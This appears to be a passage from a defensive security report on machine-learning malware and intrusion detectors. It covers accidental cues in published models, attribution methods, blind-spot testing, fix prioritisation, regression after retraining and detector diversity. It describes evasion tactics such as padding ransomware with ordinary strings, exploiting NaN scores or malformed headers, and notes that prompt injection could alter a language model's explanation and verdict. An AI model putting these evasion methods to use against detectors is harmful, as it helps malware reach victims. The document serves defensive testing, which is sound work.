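For most detectors, secrecy delays attackers, and the delay matters more the sooner their knowledge goes out of date. According to Permeh, Cylance retrained its models about every six months. An attacker who found the bias in the first week after retraining could have used it for about 25 more weeks. Weekly retraining would shorten that period only if it removed the weakness. Lowd and Meek left open whether knowledge of a filter would still help after the filter was retrained, but transfer between separately trained models suggests that some of it would.

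The mail service can measure whether retraining removes a weakness in its own detector. A tester collects altered files that evade the current model, keeps them out of the training data, and resubmits them after each update. If 18 of 20 still get through after three updates, retraining isn't removing the weakness, and the service can't count on secrecy to protect it once somebody finds the same files.

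## What the detector's own users cannot see

A mail service can retest an evasive file only after someone finds it, and most misses look like correct verdicts. Suppose an attacker hides ransomware inside an ordinary office program. The combined file calls encryption functions, is not packed and contains 40 ordinary strings, so the toy detector scores it −3.5, the same as the word processor that can encrypt documents. The detector passes both files, and an analyst who sees only "benign" or "−3.5" can't tell that one verdict is wrong.

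This attacker may know nothing about the detector and may have chosen the office program only because the recipient was likely to open it. If the file arrives, the attacker can keep sending it without learning why it worked.

Random checks would rarely find the malicious files that the detector misses. Of the 998,011 attachments that the mail service passes each day, 10 are malicious, or about one in 100,000. An analyst who reviewed 12 files an hour would need about 8,300 hours to check that many. In practice, staff learn of a miss when a recipient complains or a computer becomes infected. If they can't see what evidence the model used, they may block that one file without fixing the model's blind spot.

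False alarms get more attention than missed attacks because somebody has to deal with them. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022 for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. The participants would abandon a tool that raised too many false alarms, but they were more tolerant of missed attacks, partly because they expected other tools to catch them. That works only if the tools don't all miss the same attacks, and thousands of files in the EMBER2024 dataset initially got past every product on VirusTotal.

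### How accidental cues produce good test results

An accidental cue is a property that separates malicious items from benign ones in the training data but has nothing to do with the attack. If the test data come from the same source, the cue works there too, so the model does well.

Arp and colleagues showed that a researcher who ignores where Android apps come from may train a malware detector to tell app stores apart instead. About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo, a large public collection, come from Google Play, but about 70% of the apps that at least ten antivirus scanners flag come from Chinese app stores.

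To measure the effect, they trained a model on DREBIN's features with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. They replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play. Recall, the share of malware that the model caught, fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so a team that looked at accuracy alone would hardly have noticed the change. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address play.google.com, which a malicious app can easily contain.

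In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) found more extreme cases among published models of network traffic. Their tool, Trustee, trains a decision tree to imitate a complicated model, then cuts the tree down to a few rules a person can read.

One of the models was a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic, which travels through an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. Its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. A decision tree that used only three bytes of each sample gave the same answer as the network in every test case, although those bytes contained no information about VPN use. The network had learned to recognise the recording format. The recordings of ordinary traffic included a type of header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held different kinds of data.

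Another model detected Heartbleed, an attack that makes a vulnerable server send back part of its memory. The model had a perfect score, but the test data contained only three examples of the attack, and in the recorded attacks the attacker had left the connection open. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection once the server had leaked its data, and the model caught none. An attacker could easily close the connection without knowing the detector existed.

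The third model, nPrintML, used 4,480 individual bits from packet headers and achieved an F1 score of 99.9 out of 100. It relied heavily on the "time to live", a number that the sender's operating system sets and each router reduces by one. The attacks in the training data came from outside the test network and the benign traffic came from inside, so this number separated them. When Jacobs and colleagues tried the model on traffic from a university campus, it recognised none of the 1,344 flows from denial-of-service attempts and only 14% of the port scans, in which an attacker looks for open services. The researchers labelled the campus traffic using alerts from a rule-based detector, which also makes mistakes, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain a result of zero.

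These were research models, and Jacobs and colleagues could examine only the few whose data and code were public. They say their cases don't represent the field. Arp and colleagues sampled more broadly and found accidental cues in 20% of 30 papers from leading security conferences. That may be an underestimate, because they couldn't rule the problem out in some papers that didn't try to explain the model's decisions.

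Later work has focused on the data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a platform for collecting network traffic. Its developers trained four models, and the top of the explanatory tree was the same for all four, so choosing a different model would not have helped. The models again relied on the time to live, because nearly all the machines producing benign traffic had the same value. After the researchers changed how they collected data, the models switched to another accidental cue, the amount of data a computer offers to accept at the start of a connection. They then collected more varied benign traffic and found no obvious cue in the third round. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) looks for such cues in encrypted traffic.

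### Splitting a score into its parts

An attribution divides a model's score among the features that produced it. For the toy detector, this only requires writing out the sum:

| Part of the score | Packed ransomware | Ransomware inside an office program |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption calls | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Packed code | +1.5 | 0 |
| Ordinary strings | 0 | −4.0 |
| Bias | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Score | 2.0 | −3.5 |

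In the second file, 40 ordinary strings outweigh the encryption calls. The word processor has the same attribution, so the pattern doesn't prove that the second file is malicious. But it does show that the detector will pass any program that encrypts files if the program contains enough menu labels.

A neural network's score is not such a simple sum, so analysts use methods that approximate it with one. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an item, records the model's score for each and fits a weighted sum to those scores. SHAP calculates how much each feature changes the score, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Both methods explain one verdict at a time, whereas Trustee's tree approximates the whole model.

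### Looking for blind spots

Testing a detector by subgroup doesn't require an explanation method. The mail service's detector catches 990 of 1,000 malicious attachments. If 20 of the 1,000 are spreadsheets and all ten misses are among them, the detector catches only half of the malicious spreadsheets, although its overall rate is 99%. Twenty files are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could be from about 27% to 73%. But the result is a good reason to collect more. Grouping attachments by malware family, file source or message language is also useful.

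The tester should also split the files by date, training the model only on files that appeared before a certain day and testing it on later ones, month by month. Mixing old and new files lets the model learn from attacks that nobody had seen when the test files appeared. Arp and colleagues ignored dates in their Android experiment and acknowledge that this overstates performance, so even the lower recall of 84.6% is probably too high.

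Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, an intrusion detector that feeds 115 features into a group of neural networks, with a simple rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets and the rule caught 99.6%. In the recording, all benign activity appeared to stop when the attack began. A test that such a simple rule can pass is too easy to show much about Kitsune, and passing it doesn't make the rule a good detector.

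Next, the tester removes features from the test files only, to measure how much the existing model depends on them, and then retrains the model without them to see whether other features are enough to classify accurately. Arp and colleagues ran both tests on two models that identify a program's author, using entries from a programming contest. Many contestants had pasted the same unused code into each of their entries. Deleting unused code from the test files reduced accuracy by 48%, but after retraining the loss was only 6% to 7%.

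They found this recovery encouraging because the retrained models used more reliable features. Jacobs and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar result. They removed nPrintML's most important features one after another, retraining it each time. With only the bits of a single header field left, its F1 score was still 99.0, which they took as a sign that the data were full of accidental cues. Good performance after removal can therefore mean that the model now relies on better evidence or on another bad cue. Testers need fresh data from another source to tell which, like the campus traffic that nPrintML failed on.

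The tester should also inspect attributions for alerts and for a sample of passed files, and ask someone who knows the attacks whether the leading features make sense. Arp and colleagues examined VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for security flaws in source code. An opening bracket was among the ten most important symbols in 61% of the code samples, although brackets are common in both safe and flawed code. A simpler model with one eighteenth as many parameters found 96.3% of the flaws, compared with VulDeePecker's 81.8% at the same false-positive rate.

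The operator can sometimes avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, includes a worked example on traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers). A decision tree with nine nodes had a balanced accuracy of 83.6%, averaged over its accuracy on malicious and benign traffic, which was only slightly worse than a more complex model. That is far too inaccurate to block mail automatically, but the designers could check the other model's explanations against the tree.

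### How far to trust an explanation

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. The attribution for packed ransomware gives ordinary strings a contribution of 0, because the file has none. Another method might compare the file with a typical benign program that has 20 ordinary strings, no encryption calls and no packing. That program scores −3.5. The ransomware scores 5.5 more, with 2.0 from encryption calls, 1.5 from packing and 2.0 from the missing strings. An analyst who used only the second method would conclude that the lack of strings mattered as much as the encryption calls.

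Explanation methods also disagree when features provide overlapping evidence. Suppose a detector adds 2.0 to a file's score if the file is packed, calls encryption functions, or both. When both are true, removing either feature leaves the score unchanged, so a method that removes one feature at a time gives each a contribution of 0. SHAP would give each 1.0. This overlap also complicates the check in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025), which relies on accuracy falling when an important feature is removed. If another feature can take its place, accuracy may not fall at all.

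According to the three-byte tree, changing those bytes should have made the VPN classifier misclassify every VPN sample. When Jacobs and colleagues changed them, the F1 score stayed at 95.5. The classifier could use other accidental cues nearby. Average recall fell to 55.5%, close to guessing, only when they altered the first 128 bytes.

The Heartbleed tree failed in the other direction. Its main rule classified unusually large server replies as Heartbleed. The 1,000 new attacks produced replies of about the same size, so the model should have caught them if the tree described it correctly. Both trees had matched their models almost perfectly on the original data, but they predicted poorly how the models would handle altered inputs. Attackers often alter their inputs, so a close match on ordinary files doesn't prove that an explanation will hold during an attack.

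Trees can also vary between runs. Jacobs and colleagues ran a reduced version of their method 50 times on the Heartbleed model. The trees mostly agreed, but a few matched the others' answers only about 80% of the time. The full version of Trustee therefore builds several trees and keeps the one that agrees best with the rest.

An attacker can sometimes control an explanation by changing the file. Unpacked ransomware with three ordinary strings gets exactly the same score and attribution as the harmless backup tool that the toy detector wrongly flags. If analysts have learned to dismiss alerts that look like the backup tool, they may release the ransomware even though the detector flagged it.

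Attackers can also target the explanation method itself. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2023) lists one such attack, TAMP-X, which targets text classifiers by tampering with activations, the values a neural network computes internally. An attacker who can only send emails would not normally have access to these. Explanations written by a language model are easier to attack from outside, because a prompt injection in the suspicious file could change both the explanation and the verdict.

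Explanations can expose tampering too. In *secml*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2019) altered only the licence plate in a photograph of a racing car until a neural network classified the car as a tiger. An attribution method then highlighted the area around the plate. The example used a single image, and the attack was not designed to mislead the attribution method.

### What analysts do with explanations

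Of the 18 practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed, 15 thought explanations that highlight important features would help, and 16 said the same about explanations that show similar examples. But only three had come across each type before, so most were judging it from a description. The sample included seven managers and only two people whose job title was security analyst.

Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the attack. Attributions mainly help with checking the model. One manager compared an alert to a car's "check engine light" and wanted to know which addresses and ports to block. Another said that people always investigate before acting on an alert, whatever the tool reports. A third participant worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

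One engineer suggested using the detector's alerts to look for its blind spots. When it flags a network packet, the analyst could look up similar packets that it passed earlier and investigate why the verdicts differ. A mail service could do the same with attachments. Analysts might find earlier misses this way while reviewing far fewer items than in a random check.

Newer work mostly addresses the form of the explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (2025) argues that low-level features may mean little to analysts, who think in terms of attackers' methods. *PROVEX* (2025) describes a tool that picks out suspicious events, such as a web server starting a command shell. Its developers and their colleagues found the output helpful, but they are not neutral judges. *ContextBuddy* (2025) reports a user study of a tool that selects relevant context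 for an alert, but the participants weren't experts.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) describes a controlled study of practitioners that compared written reasons, confidence displays, counterfactual explanations (which describe a change that would reverse the verdict) and combinations of these. The style of explanation significantly affected how accurately participants made decisions, how hard they had to think and how well their trust matched the system's reliability. A badly designed explanation could therefore do harm even if the attribution behind it is correct.

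*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports little evidence on how these displays affect analysts' decisions, especially where one kind of mistake does more harm than the other, as in malware detection. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) names poor integration with analysts' existing tools as one of the most persistent obstacles, along with explanations that don't match security concepts and delays during live investigations. An operator should test any explanation display on its own analysts by showing them a mixture of correct and incorrect verdicts and counting how many of the detector's mistakes they notice with and without the display.

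### Whether explanations help attackers

The objection to explanations is that attackers can use them too. An outsider needed four exact scores to work out the toy detector's weights. With attributions, they would need to submit only one packed program that calls encryption functions and contains ten ordinary strings. The detector would return +2.0, +1.5, −1.0 and −1.5, which reveal the whole model. A counterfactual explanation would help an attacker even more. For packed ransomware, it might read "benign if the file had 20 ordinary strings". This would help an analyst find the detector's weakness, but an attacker could add the strings and evade detection.

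Attackers can learn about a detector even when its operator withholds explanations. Wenke Lee pointed out at the National Academies workshop that they can still send test packets and see which ones get through. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against attackers with white-box access where possible, following the cryptographers' principle that a system should be secure even if attackers know how it works. If the operator hides explanations from its own staff, the people who could repair a weakness may learn of it only after attackers do.

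This reply is convincing for a mail service that runs its own detector, because its analysts can see full attributions while senders see nothing. It is less convincing for a company that sells a detector, since an attacker can become a customer, and Cylance's detailed logs helped researchers bypass its detector. One manager interviewed by Mink and colleagues wanted to redact explanations and give customers more detail as trust grew. A vendor could show most customers a general reason, such as "behaves like ransomware", and keep the feature names and weights for its own staff. Customers would then have to rely on the vendor to look for blind spots, or test the product on their own files.

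### Whether opacity is a route of attack

Removing the opacity would not by itself stop these attacks. If the mail service's staff could see every weight in the toy detector, packed ransomware with 20 added strings would still score 0.0 and pass. A file that produces a score of "not a number" would also pass. Jacobs and colleagues could see why the Heartbleed model was unreliable, but the model still missed all 1,000 attacks. If a detector made no mistakes, hiding its reasoning from its owner wouldn't let any malicious files through.

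Opacity doesn't cause wrong verdicts. When a detector misses unaltered malware that falls into a blind spot, the attacker has neither crafted an input nor exploited a bug. The miss still comes from a weakness in the learned function rather than from opacity, because the repair would be better training data or better features.

Opacity is closest to being a separate attack route when the attacker targets the analyst. In the backup-tool example, the detector correctly flagged the ransomware, but a person released it because they couldn't tell it from a harmless program using the available evidence. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* warns that opaque tools lead people to trust them too much or too little, and an attacker could benefit from either. The attacker still needs a file that looks harmless on the features the analyst can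 see, so designing it is much like crafting an input for a model.

A detector's opacity to its own operator mainly affects how long an attack keeps working. Suppose an attacker spends ten eight-hour days finding a file that evades the detector, then delivers three copies a day. If the operator closes the gap after two days, the attacker has delivered six copies, at about 13 hours of work each. If nobody notices for 90 days, the total is 270 copies, at about 18 minutes each. The same applies to a parser bug. Opacity to outsiders helps the operator, because it lengthens the initial ten-day search, so an operator gains most when its own staff can see into the detector and attackers can't.

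Neither Arp and colleagues nor Jacobs and colleagues measured how long blind spots last in deployed detectors, so the 90 days are only an illustration. Operators can measure this themselves. For each miss they discover, they can record when the first similar file arrived, when somebody noticed and when the fix took effect.

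## Deciding what to fix first

The mail service can't repair every weakness at once, so it has to decide which to fix first. Evtimov and colleagues recommend a long-standing security principle called the work factor. No system is perfectly secure, so a defender should look for small efforts that force attackers to make much larger ones.

The operator also has to judge the harm. *Odyssey* (Winder, Jubinski and colleagues, 2021), a guide from the research organisation MITRE, lists the kinds of harm that attacks on machine learning can cause, such as getting past a protection, running unauthorised code or reading private data. It doesn't rank the risks, because they depend on how an organisation uses the system. The operator therefore has to supply its own figures, and the ones below are invented.

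| Weakness | Attacker's cost | Harm | Staff notice after | Cost of fix | How long the fix lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A score of "not a number" counts as benign | 1 day | Ransomware reaches inboxes | 30 days | 1 staff day | As long as the new check stays in the code |
| A malformed header hides the encryption calls | 5 days | Ransomware reaches inboxes | 60 days | 4 staff days | Permanently, for this bug |
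| Added strings lower the score | 2 days | Ransomware reaches inboxes | 60 days | 20 staff days | Until attackers find another weakness |
| Keras can run code hidden in a model file | Weeks | Control of the scanner, access to mail | Unknown | 1 staff day | Until the next fault in Keras |
| Analysts can't see why a file passed | None | Other attacks last longer | Does not apply | 15 staff days | Only with regular upkeep |

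The Keras fault is unlikely to matter soon, because the attacker has to get the operator to install a model. But the harm would be severe and the fix takes a day, so the service should simply do it first. For weaknesses that let ransomware through, it can compare the fixes with a calculation:

expected deliveries = chance that someone uses the weakness × copies per day × days until staff notice

priority = expected deliveries × share the fix prevents / staff days

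Suppose an attacker sends three copies a day, and the chances of use cover the next three months:

| Weakness | Chance of use | Expected deliveries | Share prevented | Prevented per staff day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not a number" | 20% | 0.2 × 3 × 30 = 18 | 100% | 18 |
| Malformed header | 20% | 0.2 × 3 × 60 = 36 | 100% | 9 |
| Added strings | 50% | 0.5 × 3 × 60 = 90 | 40% | 1.8 |

The added strings would do the most harm, but fixing them comes last because retraining is slow and only partly effective. The order doesn't depend much on the guesses. Patching the parser stays ahead of retraining unless the chance that someone exploits the header bug is below 4%.

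Making the detector less opaque prevents no deliveries by itself, so its value depends on which other weaknesses remain. Fixing both bugs leaves 90 expected deliveries. Showing analysts the evidence behind each verdict would prevent 45 of these if it halved the time to notice an attack. That is 3 per staff day, so it ranks above retraining, which would then prevent only 18 more, or 0.9 per staff day. Because each repair can change the value of the others, the service should recalculate the list after each one.

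### How long a repair lasts

A patched parser stays patched unless a later change brings the bug back, but a retrained model may start missing files that the old one caught, even if it is better overall. *Positive-Congruent Training*, a 2020 paper on image classifiers, calls such a case a negative flip and defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that the old model labelled correctly and the new one labels wrongly.

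Suppose the mail service tests an update on 1,000 malicious files. The old model caught 990 of them. The new model catches eight of the ten that the old one missed, but misses three that the old one caught. Its total is 995, so the update looks like a clear improvement, although three old attacks work again.

In *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) measured this in detectors that they updated with three months of new apps at a time. Nobody had altered the malware to get past the new versions. On a dataset of 75,000 apps, a neural network updated only on the newest apps had an average negative flip rate of 3.17% for malware. Training on all the earlier apps as well cut this to 1.16%, but antivirus companies often receive too many files to do that. The rate reached 6.44% for simpler detectors that add up weighted features.

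The researchers then added a training penalty for outputs that differ from the old model's, especially on files the old model got right. This reduced the neural network's rate from 3.17% to 1.05%. On a second dataset the rate fell from 2.92% to 1.75%, but the share of malware caught also fell, from 84.9% to 81.3%. A service that wants fewer old attacks to return may therefore have to miss more malware overall.

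Making a model more robust can also make it vulnerable to attacks that the old model resisted. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compared seven image classifiers. When a more robust model replaced a less robust one, an attack succeeded on roughly 2% to 6% of images where it had failed against the old model. The researchers ran a new attack search against each model, so replaying old crafted images might have missed these failures. They didn't test malware detectors, which may behave differently.

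A retrained model also takes time to deploy. Evtimov and colleagues found that other code often relied on a model's outputs following a familiar pattern, so engineers couldn't replace the model quickly. They suggest leaving the model unchanged at first and putting a separate check in front of it. For example, the mail service could hold programs that contain long lists of menu labels but no menu. An attacker would soon find a way around this rule, but it could protect the service while staff retrain the model.

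### What a second detector adds

Adding another detector can be easier than repairing the one in use. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If they share a blind spot and miss exactly the same attacks, both miss 10%, so the second detector adds nothing. The general formula is:

share both miss = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

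Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. For two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks, the combined miss rate is 1% + 9% × r. If r is 0.5, the pair lets through 5.5% of attacks.

To measure the correlation, a tester runs the same malicious files through both detectors and counts the misses they have in common. The results for 1,000 files might be:

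| | Detector B catches | Detector B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A catches | 840 | 60 |
| Detector A misses | 60 | 40 |

Each detector misses 100 of the 1,000 files. Both miss the same 40 files, or 4%, compared with the 1% expected if their misses were independent, so r = (4% − 1%) / 9% = 0.33. Detector B therefore misses 40% of the files that get past detector A, which is the figure that matters most to someone considering B as a backup. A test with only 100 files would be too small, because two independent detectors with these miss rates would share only about one miss on average.

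The tester should repeat the count for each file type. Suppose half the attacks are documents and half are programs, and each detector misses 20% of the documents but none of the programs. Each detector then misses 10% of all attacks, and multiplying those rates predicts that 1% of attacks will get past both. But even if the detectors' misses are independent among documents, 4% of documents get past both, which is 2% of all attacks.

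The count should also include files crafted to evade detector A, because two detectors that make different mistakes on ordinary malware may still share a weakness. If both rate a file as less suspicious when it contains ordinary strings, adding those strings would defeat both. If they share a parser, a single malformed header would hide the encryption calls from both. A second detector that runs the program and monitors its behaviour is more likely to fail in different ways.

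There is some evidence that using several detectors helps. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an analysis of 1,599 malware samples, collected over 178 days and scanned with 32 antivirus products, that suggested significant gains from using more than one product. But the analysis covered the products' signature engines, so it can't show whether learned models have independent blind spots. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, by the same group, says such evidence is rare, although security advice commonly recommends using several kinds of detector.

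Studies of other systems also warn against assuming independence. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that this assumption overstates the effort an attacker needs to get through a network of varied software, especially when the software is poor, but does not overstate two other measures of security. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of notes on self-driving vehicles, calls the correlation between failures the key factor in how much diversity helps. It found little practical advice on training components to fail differently.

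### One attack from first query to discovery

The three routes can also combine in one attack. Suppose an attacker emails nearly identical programs to their own accounts and learns that adding ordinary strings gets a file past the mail scanner. They add such strings to real ransomware and send three copies a day to other people. Analysts see only "benign" next to each file, and for 60 days nobody connects the victims' encrypted computers with the scanner.

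The service could delay its response when it receives a series of similar files, which might stop 30% of these attackers. The rest would guess that strings help, or find out by testing a substitute model. It could also retrain the model, or scan delivered attachments again after 30 days with updated detectors. If rescanning works, it cuts the time to discovery from 60 days to 30. In the table below, the column of deliveries prevented assumes an attacker who keeps sending copies, and the last column assumes one who needs to deliver only one:

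| Where to break the attack | Staff days | Deliveries prevented per staff day | Fall in the chance of a single delivery, per staff day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay responses to similar files | 5 | 5.4 | 3 percentage points |
| Retrain the model | 20 | 1.8 | 1 percentage point |
| Rescan delivered files | 3 | 15 | 0 |

Rescanning is the easiest defence against attackers who work in bulk, and nobody has to understand the original verdict to do it. EMBER2024 includes files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first but some later caught, so a second scan can work. We can't tell from these files how often it does, because the researchers kept only the missed files that products later caught.

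But rescanning doesn't stop the attacker in the mail scanner's profile, who wants to deliver a single program. Against that attacker, delaying responses takes the least work of the three. The service could do both in eight staff days, less than half the time retraining takes.

### Whether the model has to be robust

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025) that most organisations don't need to harden their models yet. They define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, and suggest that changing other parts of the system often lowers the probability for less money. Robust training takes far more computing power than standard training and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary items.

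Their formula for the break-even point, leaving out the cost of training, is:

largest acceptable loss of accuracy = A × p

A is the original model's accuracy and p is the share of items that are adversarial attacks. If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of items are attacks, a robust replacement is worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. The formula assumes that every attack defeats the original model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary items.

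The formula also treats a successful attack as no worse than an ordinary mistake, which matters a great deal for the mail service. Suppose 100 of its million daily attachments are crafted attacks. Under the formula, hardening is then worthwhile only if it adds no more than about 100 mistakes a day. If hardening raised the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, it would add 3,996 false alerts a day, far over that limit.

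But if hardening stopped all 100 attacks, the service would take on about 40 false alerts for each one. At 12 alerts an hour, an analyst would need less than three and a half hours to check them, or less than seven if hardening stopped only half the attacks. Ransomware can easily cost a company more than that much of an analyst's time, although blocked invoices and other legitimate mail would add to the cost of hardening. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude.

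Raff and colleagues support their case with eight examples. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to fool a government face-recognition system and issue invoices worth $77 million. They suggest registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key, which would have made the weakness in face recognition much less useful to the criminals. In another example, researchers defeated face recognition by wearing a printed pattern on a hat, but a person could easily notice the pattern.

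Their treatment of the Proofpoint case is less convincing. They say the email filter needed no particular repair because the researchers had not attacked other parts of the system, and they cite the company's own response. But MITRE ATLAS reports that the crafted emails got past the filter.

The strongest objection comes from the paper itself. Raff and colleagues call robust machine learning "one of the only viable options" against the Cylance attack, because anyone could obtain the product and study it. They also accept that if a company improves only its other defences, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. This may happen sooner for a malware detector, which faces opponents every day, than for most of the companies they have in mind.

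Their argument therefore supports fixing the mail scanner's bugs first, but not leaving the model alone permanently. Fixing both bugs may push more attackers towards adding strings. If the chance that someone uses that weakness rose from 50% to 70%, expected deliveries would rise from 90 to 126, and retraining would become a higher priority.

### What to log and when to test again

Winder and colleagues warn that manipulated decisions are much harder to recognise than abnormal program behaviour, so the service needs more than crash reports. For each attachment, it should record a hash, the features, the score and threshold, the scanners that examined it, any parser warnings, and the versions of the model, parser and rules. If a file later turns out to be malicious, staff can use these records to find similar files and work out whether the parser or the model failed. Feature logs can reveal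 private information about mail and would help an attacker who stole them, so the service should restrict access to them and delete them after a fixed time.

Raff and colleagues also recommend auditing a random sample of predictions to estimate an upper bound on how common attacks could be. For the mail service, that bound would be loose. If analysts checked 1,000 passed attachments and found no attacks, the share of attacks among all passed attachments could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 a day, which is three times the number of malicious attachments the service receives. Analysts will find more missed attacks by focusing on suspicious groups, such as programs that passed despite calling encryption functions. They can keep a small random sample to look for attacks that nobody expected.

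The service should retest the detector after any change to the model, threshold, parser, libraries or order of scanners. A confirmed miss, a newly published attack, a leak of the model or a sudden rise in parser errors should also trigger a retest. Each retest should replay a fixed collection of old files to show which attacks work again, and run a new search against the updated detector, which can find attacks that never worked before. The service should decide in advance which negative flips (files the old version classified correctly and the new one gets wrong) would block a release. It might allow a few among rare, harmless test viruses but none among current ransomware.

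A sound test report lets someone else repeat the test and judge how far to rely on it. It should state:

- the exact versions tested, which other defences were switched on, and the attacker profile
- the false-positive rate, with the number of benign files used to measure it
- how many files the tester tried to alter, how many still worked, and how many of those got through
- the attacks used, including any designed around the detector's defences, and the results at each budget
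- negative flips since the previous version, listed by file type
- anything the tester left out, such as the parser or a new file format

For example, a tester might alter 20 ransomware programs, find that 17 still work and get three of those past the detector. The measured success rate is 18% (3 of 17), but with so few files the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 43%. The tester should report that range and which changes to the detector would make the result out of date.
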